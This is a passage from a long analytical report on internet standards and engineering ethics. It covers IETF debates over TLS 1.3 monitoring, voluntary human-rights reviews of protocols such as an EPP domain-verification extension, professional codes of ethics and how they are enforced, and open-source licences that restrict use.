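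By the IETF's definitions, a bank that inspects traffic between its own servers is neither wiretapping nor attacking anyone, since it controls both ends and has agreed to the inspection. Farrell and Tschofenig had also written that making networks unmanageable was "not an acceptable outcome". But because the proposal needed no change to browsers, a public website could have used the same method and given its key to a spy agency without telling its visitors. The protocol had no way to limit the method to people who shared the operators' legitimate purpose.

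Green and colleagues' draft expired in January 2018 without being adopted by the working group. A follow-up, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, would have required both browser and server to grant access explicitly, so that access would not be secret. The IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without either mechanism.

Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients reject static DH*, reports that ETSI, a European standards body, had formalized a mechanism very similar to the operators' idea, and argues that browsers and other clients should refuse to connect to servers that use it. The IETF could keep a function out of its own standard but could not stop another organization from standardizing it, an outcome the steering group had asked about in 1999.

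RFC 7258 was only partly responsible for these changes. Engineers had begun to push for forward secrecy in other standards before it appeared, and Farrell writes that the group started work on TLS 1.3 mainly because of attacks on earlier versions. TLS 1.3 also encrypts more of the opening exchange between browser and server, a change he does attribute fairly directly to the Snowden documents. The main effect of RFC 7258 was that designers now had to justify any choice that made monitoring easier, and the operators never persuaded the TLS group that their needs justified one.

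### Objections from governments, and surveillance by employers

Working groups have since cited RFC 7258 to justify more work on privacy, including encryption for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. In the same collection, Farzaneh Badii, a specialist in human rights and internet governance, reports that critics of DNS encryption want to protect children online and to preserve police access to data. Encryption can also stop a bank from detecting fraud by its own employees. Badii accepts that rights conflict here and wants engineers to state the trade-offs openly.

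Farrell answers that weakening encryption leaves everyone less secure, as the IAB and IESG argued in 1996. Bellovin adds that intelligence agencies have other methods, such as hacking particular computers to read messages before encryption or after decryption. This weakens the claim that encryption ends investigations, though a small police force may lack the NSA's skills.

Some of the engineers' suspicions of the NSA were better founded than others. Farrell describes a random-number generator in a US government standard that was deliberately designed so that the NSA could exploit it. Engineers also adopted new elliptic curves, which are used in encryption, partly because they distrusted the ones in US government standards, though Farrell concedes that this concern may have been unfounded.

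Engineers are least consistent in how they treat companies. RFC 7258 covers commercial monitoring as well as government spying, and Farrell considers many advertising schemes egregious examples of such monitoring. Protocols cannot prevent much of this, because companies share the data after it has safely arrived. But Farrell thinks engineers are less annoyed by legal surveillance when the companies responsible are "major employers of Internet engineers". He expects regulators, rather than the leaders of internet bodies, to force those companies to behave better.

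## Why is human-rights review of internet protocols voluntary?

In October 2014, five months after the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack, two advocates asked its engineers to consider human rights in general, including free expression, assembly and non-discrimination. Ten years of work produced two sets of voluntary guidelines. The immediate reason they are voluntary is that they come from a research body with no power over standards. That is only part of the explanation, because the IETF could have adopted a rule of its own, as it did for surveillance.

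### A research group beside the standards body

The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) publishes in the same RFC series as the IETF and holds sessions at the same meetings. The IETF works on engineering and standards, while the IRTF studies longer-term questions. According to its *HRPC @ IETF 126 Vienna* slides, the IRTF "is not a standards development organisation".

The IRTF's Human Rights Protocol Considerations group began with a conversation about human rights and engineering between Joana Varon, Niels ten Oever and Avri Doria. They were at a boat party held by APC, a network of digital-rights organizations, during a 2014 conference in Istanbul. Varon ran a digital-rights organization in Brazil, ten Oever worked for a free-expression organization in Britain, and Doria was a long-time IETF engineer. The IRTF chartered the group in December 2015. About 75 people took part between 2014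 and 2017, roughly a third each from industry, advocacy organizations and universities, according to Cath, in *The Technology We Choose to Create*.

The group has published two RFCs. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280; ten Oever and Cath, 2017) set out the research and a first version of the guidelines. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620; Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updated the guidelines.

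Both documents have *informational* status, which means they are not on the standards track and nobody has to follow them. RFC 9620 records the consensus of the research group alone and states that it "is not an IETF product and is not a standard". The IETF's steering group examined it before publication only to check that it did not conflict with the IETF's own work.

The IRTF still lists the group as active in 2026, and the group met in Shenzhen in March and in Vienna in July. Its agendas, such as the IRTF's *Agenda IETF126* (2026), consist mainly of talks on subjects such as child safety and cloud computing, and list no protocol reviews. The IRTF lists four unfinished drafts from the group, all expired. The July slides show two of them, on freedom of association and on abuse by intimate partners, under the heading "Active", which the slides themselves put in quotation marks. A new charter,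 proposed in November 2023 and still awaiting approval, states that the group "does not set policy for the IETF".

### How a review works

Any participant, including a draft protocol's authors, an advocate or somebody from an affected community, can review the draft for its effects on human rights. Reviewers can do this at any stage, but Grover and ten Oever warn that a review during the Last Call is less likely to change much. The IRTF's *Human Rights Reviews* page describes reviews as "individual contributions". A reviewer can send one to the working group, which has no special duty to answer it.

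Reviewers usually go through a questionnaire. They can also read the draft and speculate about its effects, interview its authors, other experts or people it may affect, or study software that already uses it. Authors who have been interviewed may pay more attention to the published review.

The questionnaire covers about 20 topics. Some are ordinary engineering, such as whether a protocol works over slow connections. Others concern censorship, anonymity, accessibility and remedy. Grover and ten Oever do not recommend particular answers, because IETF protocols vary too much. They also do not tell designers how to balance rights against other goals. A designer could therefore complete the questionnaire, find that a protocol makes censorship easy, and publish the protocol unchanged without departing from the guidelines.

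One of the best-documented reviews concerns the sale of domain names. When somebody buys a name, the seller, called a *registrar*, sends the order to a *registry*, the organization that runs a whole ending such as .com. They communicate through the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP). Some countries require a check on the buyer or the name first, so James Gould of Verisign, the company that runs .com, drafted an extension to EPP that would carry proof of the check. It would work like this:

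1. The registrar sends the domain name to a verifier. For some checks it also sends the buyer's name, address, telephone number and email address.
2. The verifier compares these with local rules, for example to see whether the name is prohibited.
3. If the verifier approves, it issues a digitally signed code.
4. The registrar attaches the code to the order. A registry that requires a code rejects any order without one.

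Gurshabad Grover, then at the Centre for Internet and Society in India, sent the working group a review on September 20, 2018, according to CIS India's *Human rights review of the verification code extension for EPP*. The table applies seven topics from RFC 9620 to the extension. Most of the answers come from Grover's *HR Review* (2018), which used similar questions from RFC 8280. Grover did not discuss intermediaries or accessibility, so the answers on those topics are inferred from the extension's design.

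| Topic | Question | The verification extension |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | Does the protocol depend on functions performed between the two ends? | The verifier acts before the registrar contacts the registry, so it is not strictly an intermediary, but the buyer cannot avoid it |
| Censorship resistance | Are there choke points that a censor could use? | Yes, because the verifier can refuse to issue a code |
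| Anonymity | Are identifiers tied to real identities? | The verifier may receive the buyer's name and contact details |
| Confidentiality | Can people limit what others learn about them? | The buyer has no control over what the verifier receives |
| Reliability | Does the protocol cope with failures? | If the verifier is offline, the order cannot go through |
| Accessibility | Can people with disabilities use it? | Only companies' computers handle the code, so any barrier would be on the registrar's or verifier's website |
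| Remedy | Can a person who suffers harm obtain redress? | The verifier cannot attach reasons to a refusal, and there is no mechanism for appeal |

Grover also described how a malicious buyer could frame somebody by requesting a prohibited name using that person's details. Those details would then go to a verifier that might have links to the police.

### What the review changed

Gould thanked Grover but denied that the extension would affect anyone's rights. According to Gould, it did not specify how to verify buyers, which was a "local matter", and only gave the industry a common way to transmit the proof.

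Even so, Gould's next version, in October 2018, addressed one of Grover's complaints by making it optional for the verifier to store the data it checked, which the earlier draft had required. Gould deleted the sentence about storage in January 2019 after a comment from another participant, John Levine. Grover also asked at a meeting what would happen if a buyer's code did not arrive before the deadline, and Gould added a sentence leaving that to the registry. In the change log of the last version of *draft-ietf-regext-verificationcode*, Gould (2019) credits Grover with prompting both the optional storage and the deadline sentence. Removing the duty to store personal data was a small improvement. The deadline sentence only clarified who would decide and gave buyers no protection.

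In December, Grover proposed two new sections for the draft in an email titled *Privacy and HR considerations for draft-ietf-regext-verificationcode*. The privacy section would have required companies using the extension to tell buyers exactly what information the verifier would get. The human rights section warned of censorship, discrimination and the lack of any appeal.

Levine urged the group to ignore the proposal as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction from the WG's purpose". Roach (2018), the steering-group member responsible for the working group, disagreed in a personal capacity. Roach pointed out that most protocols would also "work" without any guidance on security, so the same complaint would apply to the security sections that the IETF requires. Roach added that the IETF had "chosen to take on" a bias toward security and privacy.

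Gould then objected that much of the text concerned the verifier's dealings with the registrar, which the draft deliberately left out. Grover replied that the draft defined the verifier's role, so the effects of that role were in scope too. Gould's technical argument was reasonable, since countries' checks differ and one design might not suit them all. But authors can easily put a harm out of scope this way, by leaving the harmful step for somebody else to specify.

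Another participant, Andrew Newton, thought Grover's text wrongly implied that the IETF was giving abusive governments a new power, since a government that can make a registry demand codes can already make it delete domain names. Ten Oever (2018) accepted that the IETF is "never solely responsible for anything", but argued that a standard normalizes verification and makes it easier. In another message, ten Oever preferred not to standardize the extension at all.

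Newton was right about a government determined to control domain names. Ten Oever's argument applies better to a less determined government, which could ask for verification more easily if registries already had the software. That is plausible, but neither Newton nor ten Oever offered evidence about how any government would behave.

The working group added neither section, and the draft expired in July 2019 without becoming a standard. The IETF's document history gives no reason, so it is unclear whether Grover's review played a part. The draft had also briefly expired in 2017, long before the review. The last version lists two programs that had already implemented the extension, one of them Verisign's own, and describes both as ready for production. Companies could therefore use the extension without the IETF's approval, just as ETSI could standardize the monitoring method that the TLS working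 group had refused.

### How often does anyone review a protocol?

Nobody seems to have published a complete count of these reviews or studied what happened to their recommendations. The IETF's steering group did not know what had happened to them either when it examined RFC 9620 before publication. The draft described the guidelines as "reviewed, tried, and tested" and linked to a collection of reviews as evidence. Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, objected to the link (IETF, 2024). The reviews recommended changes to IETF documents, including Gould's, and he had not checked whether anyone had adopted them. He suggested omitting the link, and that passage of the published RFC has none.

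People had tried out the guidelines, but it is unclear whether this improved the protocols. Cath, who interviewed 65 people and spent two years observing the IETF, reports that the advocates had "limited success" in getting engineers to use RFC 8280. This judgement is fairly credible because Cath co-wrote RFC 8280 and has little reason to understate its influence, though the fieldwork took place before RFC 9620. Researchers could settle the question by comparing each reviewed draft with its later versions, as Nishi and colleagues did for papers flagged at ICLR. The IETF's public archives of drafts and emails would make this easier than tracing rejected papers.

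### Can a protocol protect rights at all?

Cath attributes the resistance mainly to how engineers understand their work. They speak of openness, connecting networks, making systems work together, and letting anyone innovate without permission. In their view, protocols are voluntary, so engineers cannot and should not prescribe how people use them. Advocates who ask them to promote rights seem to be doing just that. When Cath told a room of network operators in 2016 that they were responsible for considering their effects on society, one of them remarked, "young female anthropologist pushes all the wrong buttons". Advocates also struggled with any value that engineers could not measure, test or observe on the network.

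This modesty conflicts with the IETF's own mission statement, which Cath quotes: "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF." Engineers also prescribe quite a lot when they insist on strong encryption, so a reluctance to prescribe cannot be the whole explanation. However, the engineers do have a good practical point. A company can ignore a voluntary standard, and can certainly ignore a section on human rights within one.

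Commercial interests are another obstacle. According to the charter of the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc)* research group, freedom and openness began to compete with other values as the internet grew and became an industry. Cath, who describes standards bodies such as the IETF as led by industry, gives the example of "spin bits", a proposed addition to the QUIC protocol that helps network operators measure traffic. Engineers had to weigh operators' need to monitor their networks against users' privacy.

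Verisign, which had applied for a patent on a verification mechanism, had a similar interest in domain verification, and its engineer decided what the draft would cover. This does not mean the company favoured censorship, since a registry has to obey the law where it does business and a common format saves everyone money. But nobody with a comparable financial interest represented the buyers who might have to hand over their addresses.

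In *Requiem for a Dream*, Mueller and Badiei (2019) challenge efforts to secure human rights through internet standards. They argue that rights are "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment", and that people who expect too much from technical design oversimplify how technology and society affect each other. The verification extension supports their argument, since abandoning it would not repeal any country's law on domain names. If the law requires verification, a buyer seeking relief needs a court or a legislature, because changing EPP would not remove the requirement.

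Grover and ten Oever concede much of this. They write that nobody can deduce a protocol's impact from its design alone, and that a full assessment must also cover how people implement and use it. They claim only that design choices can affect rights. Encryption supports this claim, because it made mass surveillance more expensive without any change in the law. Mueller and Badiei's case is therefore strong against the idea that a protocol can secure a right by itself, but much weaker against the idea that it can make a right easier or harder to violate. A human-rights section would also be one place for the open discussion of trade-offs that Badiei, writing as Badii, called for in the 2023 essays.

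Another approach is to specify whose interests come first, which a list of rights does not do. In RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), the Internet Architecture Board argued that when the interests of end users conflict with those of other parties, the IETF should favour end users. Grover and ten Oever apply this to signals that a protocol gives to network operators, advising designers to add such a signal only if it clearly benefits end users.

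End users disagree with one another. A dissident buying a domain name wants to stay anonymous, while a shopper who has lost money to a fake online store may want every seller verified. RFC 8890 recognizes that users' needs can conflict, but it cannot provide a general rule for whose should prevail. It is also only informational, so a working group that puts operators first breaks no rule.

### Why surveillance became binding and other rights did not

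The IETF made only some of its privacy guidance binding. RFC 7258 requires designers to account for pervasive monitoring, but the broader privacy advice in RFC 6973 remains optional, and Grover and ten Oever write that privacy reviews are "neither standardized nor implemented". The working group on domain names added neither of Grover's sections, one of which was on privacy. Any explanation of why review is voluntary must also explain why the IETF acted on eavesdropping in particular.

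Edward Snowden's revelations explain the timing and speed of RFC 7258 better than its subject, since the IETF had resisted weak encryption and wiretapping long before them. The revelations were also still recent when the human-rights group started. Its meetings drew up to 120 people, and in 2017 the IETF invited one of its chairs to speak at a plenary, but no rule followed.

The group's place in the IRTF is another possible reason, since the IRTF cannot write rules for the IETF. In the first draft of the research, ten Oever hoped to explore procedures for human rights like those the IETF already had for privacy and security. But the IETF adopted its rule on monitoring through its own process, and somebody could have proposed a rule on human rights the same way. The research group's two RFCs and four expired drafts include no such proposal, so nobody can be sure how the IETF would have responded.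 Levine's reaction to two advisory sections suggests consensus would have been difficult, although Roach's suggests a proposal would have had some support.

A better explanation is that the IETF's security guidelines already assumed outsiders such as eavesdroppers, and engineers can check whether encryption keeps them from reading the messages. A verifier has a role in the sale because the registry or the law requires it. Encryption would protect the buyer's address on its way to the verifier, but the verifier could still read it.

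If this explanation is right, the IETF should also have made rules about other subjects on the human-rights list when engineers could test the solution, and it did so for language. Since 1998, IETF policy has required protocols to be able to use UTF-8, an encoding that covers most of the world's writing systems. Grover and ten Oever connect this subject with free expression and cultural life, but engineers could see without a theory of rights that a protocol limited to English letters would keep much of the world from writing in its own languages.

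Protocol design can partly address censorship. A censor who can read the name of the website someone is visiting can block it. Encryption can hide that name from censors and eavesdroppers alike, so designers can justify encrypting it as protection against monitoring. Sites can also use error code 451 to report that they have withheld a page for legal reasons. The code makes censorship visible, but operators decide whether to use it. Discrimination by a verifier and the right to appeal are much harder to address in a protocol. Designers could add a field for the reasons for a refusal, but a verifier could fill it with nonsense, and only an outside authority could overturn the decision.

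This explanation rests on a handful of cases, and commercial interests may also have mattered. It still suggests that reviewers would do well to describe a harm as an attack whenever they honestly can. Grover's example of framing an innocent person is a case of impersonation, which security engineers understand well. But Grover listed it under "decentralisation", and the security section of Gould's last draft covers signatures, certificates and key lengths but not that danger. The tactic would help less when a verifier rejects a buyer because of her religion.

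Other standards bodies may make review more routine. At the Vienna meeting in July 2026, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) presented *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026). It describes guidelines under discussion at ITU-T, the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards. The guidelines build on RFCs 8280 and 9620 and include 15 screening questions, with checks before work on a standard begins, when a draft is available and before adoption. ETSI was also considering a trial of human-rights checkpoints, according to an ITU document. With scheduled checks, a review would no longer depend on a volunteer like Grover happening to read the draft. ITU-T's text was still a draft, and OHCHR asked the research group for examples of what had worked.

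## What do professional codes demand, and who enforces them?

Engineering societies have made the strongest promises to protect the public. Most of their codes contain a *paramountcy clause*, which puts public safety, health and welfare before duties to an employer or client. An engineer who puts a client ahead of public safety breaks the profession's main rule, whereas the IETF's advice to favour end users is not binding. The penalty depends largely on whether the engineer holds a licence, and most software developers do not.

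### When the public came to outrank the employer

The first American engineering codes put clients and employers ahead of the public. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told members that their first obligation was to protect the interests of their client or employer. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) explain in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that an engineer owed the public little more than accurate information about engineering. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted its first code in 1914, and it covered only duties to clients and other engineers. According to ASCE (2007), an explicit duty to the public was added in 1976.

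According to Hoke (2011), the society's general counsel, antitrust law and a corruption scandal had more to do with the timing of the change than any engineering disaster. The US Department of Justice had objected that ASCE's ban on competing by price broke antitrust law, so the society had to revise its code. Vice President Spiro Agnew then resigned over a grand jury investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract, and many engineers demanded a stronger code. The committees reviewing the old code noticed that it never mentioned public welfare, which they considered an engineer's main concern. They worked from a draft by a joint council of engineering societies and put the paramountcy clause first.

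ASCE's disciplinary committee complained that the new code was full of ambiguous phrases that would be "difficult to enforce", and that it would not cover some of the committee's own cases. The board changed one of the seven canons and adopted the code anyway. A duty to the public covers far more harms than a ban on undercutting a colleague's fee, but violations are much harder to prove.

IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, took longer to make public safety its members' first duty. In 2013 its code still required them only to "accept responsibility in making decisions consistent with" public safety. The current code requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

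### Unintended harm and misuse by others

A paramountcy clause leaves unclear whether engineers must consider harm caused by how people use their work rather than by a fault in it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has addressed this more explicitly with each version of its code. In 1972 it asked members to consider "the health, privacy, and general welfare of the public" and to warn employers or clients of adverse consequences. The 1992 version stated that well-intended work can "lead to harm unexpectedly" and required the people responsible to undo or reduce the harm. It also required thorough evaluations of computer systems "and their impacts, including analysis of possible risks" (quoted in Wright, 2007, *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity*).

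The current code, ACM (2018), keeps these duties and adds a duty to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Members should also consider whether others will use the results of their work in socially responsible ways. Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". That sentence appears under a principle about computer security, and "may be" leaves the decision to the developer.

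In one of ACM's fictional case studies, a researcher called Quinn has built a tool that links genetic test results, anonymous medical records and social media posts, and wants to release the source code so that others can check it. ACM's ethics committee warns that a release could help people identify the patients, and suggests sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms. Amos, by contrast, released OpenFace to everyone, with a sentence about which uses the developers did not support.

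ACM and IEEE's computing branch also have a joint code for software engineers, the 1999 *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. According to its preamble, software engineers can "enable others to do good or cause harm". Under the code, they should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe and does not diminish privacy or quality of life. They must disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities. Their duty is weaker for other "significant issues of social concern", which they need to report only if they already know about them, and only to their employer or client.

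The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has stricter rules about what engineers must do when a manager disagrees with them. Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. But the code has no express rule about misuse. Under the closest provision, which protects the engineer rather than the public, an employer should cover the engineer's liability if somebody uses the engineer's designs or data for a different purpose.

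| Code | A few of its words | Unintended harm? | Misuse by others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 1972 | "general welfare of the public" | In general terms | Mainly through rules on personal data |
| ACM, 1992 | "harm unexpectedly" | Yes | Only as part of assessing social consequences |
| ACM, 2018 | "misuse or harm" | Yes | Yes |
| ACM/IEEE-CS, 1999 | "enable others to do good or cause harm" | Yes | In the preamble, without a specific rule |
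| IEEE, current | "factors that might endanger the public" | Yes, as a duty to disclose dangers | Not by name |
| NSPE, current | "endanger life or property" | Yes, where safety is at stake | No |

The difference between ACM and NSPE makes sense for the work their members do. A structural engineer approves one bridge for one place and purpose, while other people can copy a program and use it in ways its author never considered.

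None of these societies appears to have revised its code in 2025 or 2026. NSPE's history of its code dates the latest change, a rule against discrimination, to 2019 (NSPE, 2026). Its Board of Ethical Review still interprets the code by publishing opinions on hypothetical cases. FL PE Matters (2025), a newsletter for Florida engineers, lists a new opinion on using artificial intelligence in engineering practice.

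### Losing a licence and losing a membership

American states license professional engineers, and a state board can revoke a licence whether or not a professional society agrees. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design, which barred them from practising as professional engineers in the state.

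Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that most engineers have no licence, so this penalty does not apply to them. One reason is that states exempt many engineers who work for industrial companies. Professional societies seldom expel or even censure anyone under their codes, so Luegenbiehl and Davis compare the codes to guides to conscience.

American law also limits what a professional society can forbid. NSPE once banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. By NSPE's account, the court held that concerns about quality should be addressed through lawful standards and regulation, and that a private association cannot address them by restraining the market.

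ACM has no licence to revoke, but it can expel members. Under the 2022 version of its enforcement procedures, it could also send a letter of admonishment, bar members from conferences or stop them publishing in its journals and proceedings. A researcher who needs papers to get a job might mind a publication ban much more than losing membership. Either penalty might make no difference to a programmer at a company, who doesn't need to join ACM to do the job.

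A complaint to ACM normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation, although the chair of the ethics committee could accept a late one. This deadline is reasonable for harassment at a conference but works badly for downstream harm, which may appear years after somebody publishes a method. If the accused member contested the finding, punishment usually required votes from three-fourths of ACM's governing council or from two members of a three-person panel. ACM has since assigned appeals to a separate committee.

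Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reports that ACM received only five to ten complaints a year under its code between 2018 and early 2023, and that two to five of them were in scope and had enough evidence to investigate. It also reports about 100 complaints a year to ACM's publications ethics and plagiarism committee. ACM keeps most cases confidential, and its lawyers warned that disclosing more would bring a significant risk of defamation suits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ACM has ever punished anyone for downstream harm.

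### Why ACM opposed licensing

ACM could have supported a stronger penalty by backing the licensing of software engineers. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license them, while ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were jointly trying to define what a software engineer should know. ACM's council opposed licensing in 1999, and the following year ACM withdrew from the joint effort, which it considered too closely tied to licensing.

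ACM called licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. Engineers broadly agree on how to calculate the load on a beam, but programmers had no comparable methods for ensuring that software was safe, so a licence might have given the public false confidence. The usual licensing exams also covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which many good programmers had never studied.

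The computer scientist David Parnas took the other side, arguing that people who build critical software should meet the same kind of professional standard as other engineers, and that the field already knew enough to teach and test one. American states got a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and the examiners discontinued it in 2019. Few employers required the licence, so the low demand does not show that licensing was a bad idea.

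ACM's argument about competence was good, but its decision against licensing left the joint code it had approved at about the same time with no penalty for people outside the society. Licensing would have done less about misuse than about incompetence anyway. An exam can identify somebody who writes unreliable train-control software, but it wouldn't stop a competent engineer from building a face-search app.

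### Two warnings about software

In the early 1970s San Francisco's new rail system, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), planned to run its trains under automatic control. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, doubted that the contractor was testing the control system properly. When their managers did not act on their warnings, they went to a member of BART's board, who made the matter public in early 1972. The board supported the managers, and BART dismissed all three engineers that March.

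BART opened in September. Three weeks later a faulty component in the control equipment made a train speed up when it should have slowed, and the train ran off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people. The engineers had questioned the control system before the accident, though they had not predicted that particular fault.

The engineers sued, and IEEE asked the court to recognize an engineer's duty to protect the public as an implied part of the employment contract. The court never ruled on this. They settled for $75,000 before trial, in part because they had at first told their managers that they had not gone to the board. IEEE later gave them an award for service in the public interest.

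In 1985, Parnas was a paid adviser on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned from its panel on computing and sent eight short essays explaining why the software could not be trustworthy. It would have to recognize missiles and decoys whose behaviour its designers could not know in advance. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and programmers would have no time to correct it during an attack. The rest of the panel disagreed and reported that the software was feasible if designers chose a less centralized system.

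Parnas had worked on military software and did not object to weapons research as such. He believed that professionals must decide for themselves whether a project benefits society and solve the real problem rather than please whoever is paying. He gave up a consulting fee but kept his university post, whereas the BART engineers lost their jobs. Some employees of AI companies have since resigned over similar doubts about their employers' work.

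In both disputes, the engineers could describe the danger as a technical defect in a particular system, much as IETF participants did with surveillance. Neither dispute concerned a general method that strangers might misuse. The engineers acted much as the codes require, but that does not show that a code prompted them.

### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether seeing a code affects what developers say they would do in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They took ethical dilemmas from 82 posts on a programmers' forum and an earlier experiment with business students, then narrowed them to 11 scenarios.

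Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The control group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other group read that the culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each scenario, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could copy work data to a personal drive or stay late at the office. Among students, 27 of the 29 who saw the code would stay late, as would 32 of the 34 who did not see it. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would write such software,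 as would 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the two groups' answers had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71 percent of those who saw the code chose one option, compared with 50 percent of the others. That 21-point gap would probably have counted as significant by itself, but researchers who run 22 comparisons should expect about one such result by luck, and McNamara and colleagues rightly corrected for this.

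Another limitation is that the control group had also read that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. McNamara and colleagues could check whether students had opened the full code but did not track whether the professionals had. They also measured intentions, and people risk nothing by refusing a manager in a questionnaire. Finally, many of the scenarios involved issues such as code quality, honesty to customers and time management, so the result is weaker evidence about downstream harm than about professional conduct in general.

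Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Research in other settings is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect, including the business-school experiment they adapted. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supports the sceptical view and cites several more studies. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) suggests a reason: codes such as ACM's often lack guidance that developers can act on. Security researchers made the same complaint about the Menlo Report. Even NSPE told its own members, in *Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?* (2019), that having a code was not enough.

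### Codes as support for people who object

A defender of codes can reply that reading a code once was never supposed to change anyone's character. By its own account, the joint ACM/IEEE-CS code gives individuals and teams an "ethical foundation" they can appeal to. It also forbids managers to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. Luegenbiehl and Davis similarly see a code as a contract between professionals who want to serve the same ideal. An engineer pressed to violate the code can then answer that any other engineer would have to refuse too.

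Their opening example shows why this might help and how easily it fails. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the company that built its boosters, opposed the launch, as had all his engineers. His boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded with seven people aboard. By then, several engineering codes had contained a paramountcy clause for years.

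Engineers who dissent on ethical grounds need practical support as well as a written code, and IEEE offered some for a time. In 1978 it set up a committee both to discipline members and to support those whose jobs were at risk because they had followed the code. It later ran a telephone line for ethical advice, which it closed in 1998. Walter Elden, who served on the committee, recounts in ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism* that a former IEEE president told the committee the society should not come between engineers and their employers on ethical matters. Elden attributes the closure to business interests, but he had campaigned for such support and lost, so his explanation warrants some caution.

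Courts have given professional codes a little weight. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against a doctor who had refused to work on a drug, but it accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy and that an employer may not dismiss somebody for refusing to violate such a policy. A specific rule helps an employee more in this kind of case than a general promise to serve the public, because a judge has to find that the employer demanded something the code clearly forbids.

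The argument from education is more promising, though nobody has tested it well. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved their joint code as a standard for teaching as well as practice, and Elden traces a lifelong interest in ethics to a university course that covered NSPE's code. McNamara and colleagues found a hint about what such courses might include. When asked about news stories, 19 of their students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The 19 may already have cared more about ethics, but a lecturer could test this by teaching the scandal to half a class before giving everyone the scenario.

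## Can an open-source licence forbid harmful uses?

ACM's ethics committee advised its fictional researcher, Quinn, to share risky code only on request and under restricted terms. An open-source developer cannot follow that advice, because an open-source licence must let everyone use the code for any purpose. Several developers have written licences that forbid harmful uses, but the organizations that define open source do not accept them as open source.

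### What a licence permits

Copyright lets a program's author decide who may copy, change and distribute it. A licence is the author's permission to do these things, usually with conditions. If somebody breaks the conditions, the author can sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement, according to *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020). The MIT licence, one of the most permissive, lets anyone use, change and sell a program as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text.

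The Free Software Foundation defines free software by four freedoms. The first, which it calls *freedom 0*, lets people run a program for any purpose. The other three let them study the program, share it and share their own modified versions.

The Open Source Initiative maintains a similar standard, the Open Source Definition. Clause 5 says a licence must not discriminate against any person or group. Clause 6, the *field-of-endeavor clause*, says it must not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) applies these rules even to some uses that are already illegal. For example, a licence may remind people to obey export laws, but it may not make obeying them a condition of using the software.

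The Open Source Initiative reviews licences and decides which ones comply with its Open Source Definition. It cannot stop anybody from using a different licence, but many distributors refuse software whose licence does not comply, or keep it separate from the rest.

### Reasons for protecting every use

Bruce Perens, who wrote the rules that became the Open Source Definition, traces clauses 5 and 6 to a University of California, Berkeley, licence that barred the South African police from using SPICE, a program that simulates electronic circuits. Perens (2019), in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, recalls that apartheid had ended by the time he came across the licence, and that the ban now applied to Black police officers too. The police had never needed a circuit simulator. Perens (1999), in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition*, writes that anyone who modified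 the program had to pass the ban on to the next user.

The Open Source Initiative says the main purpose of clause 6 was to prevent "license traps" that would keep businesses from using open-source code. That is a good reason to protect commercial use, but it has little to do with whether developers should be able to stop a secret police force from using their code.

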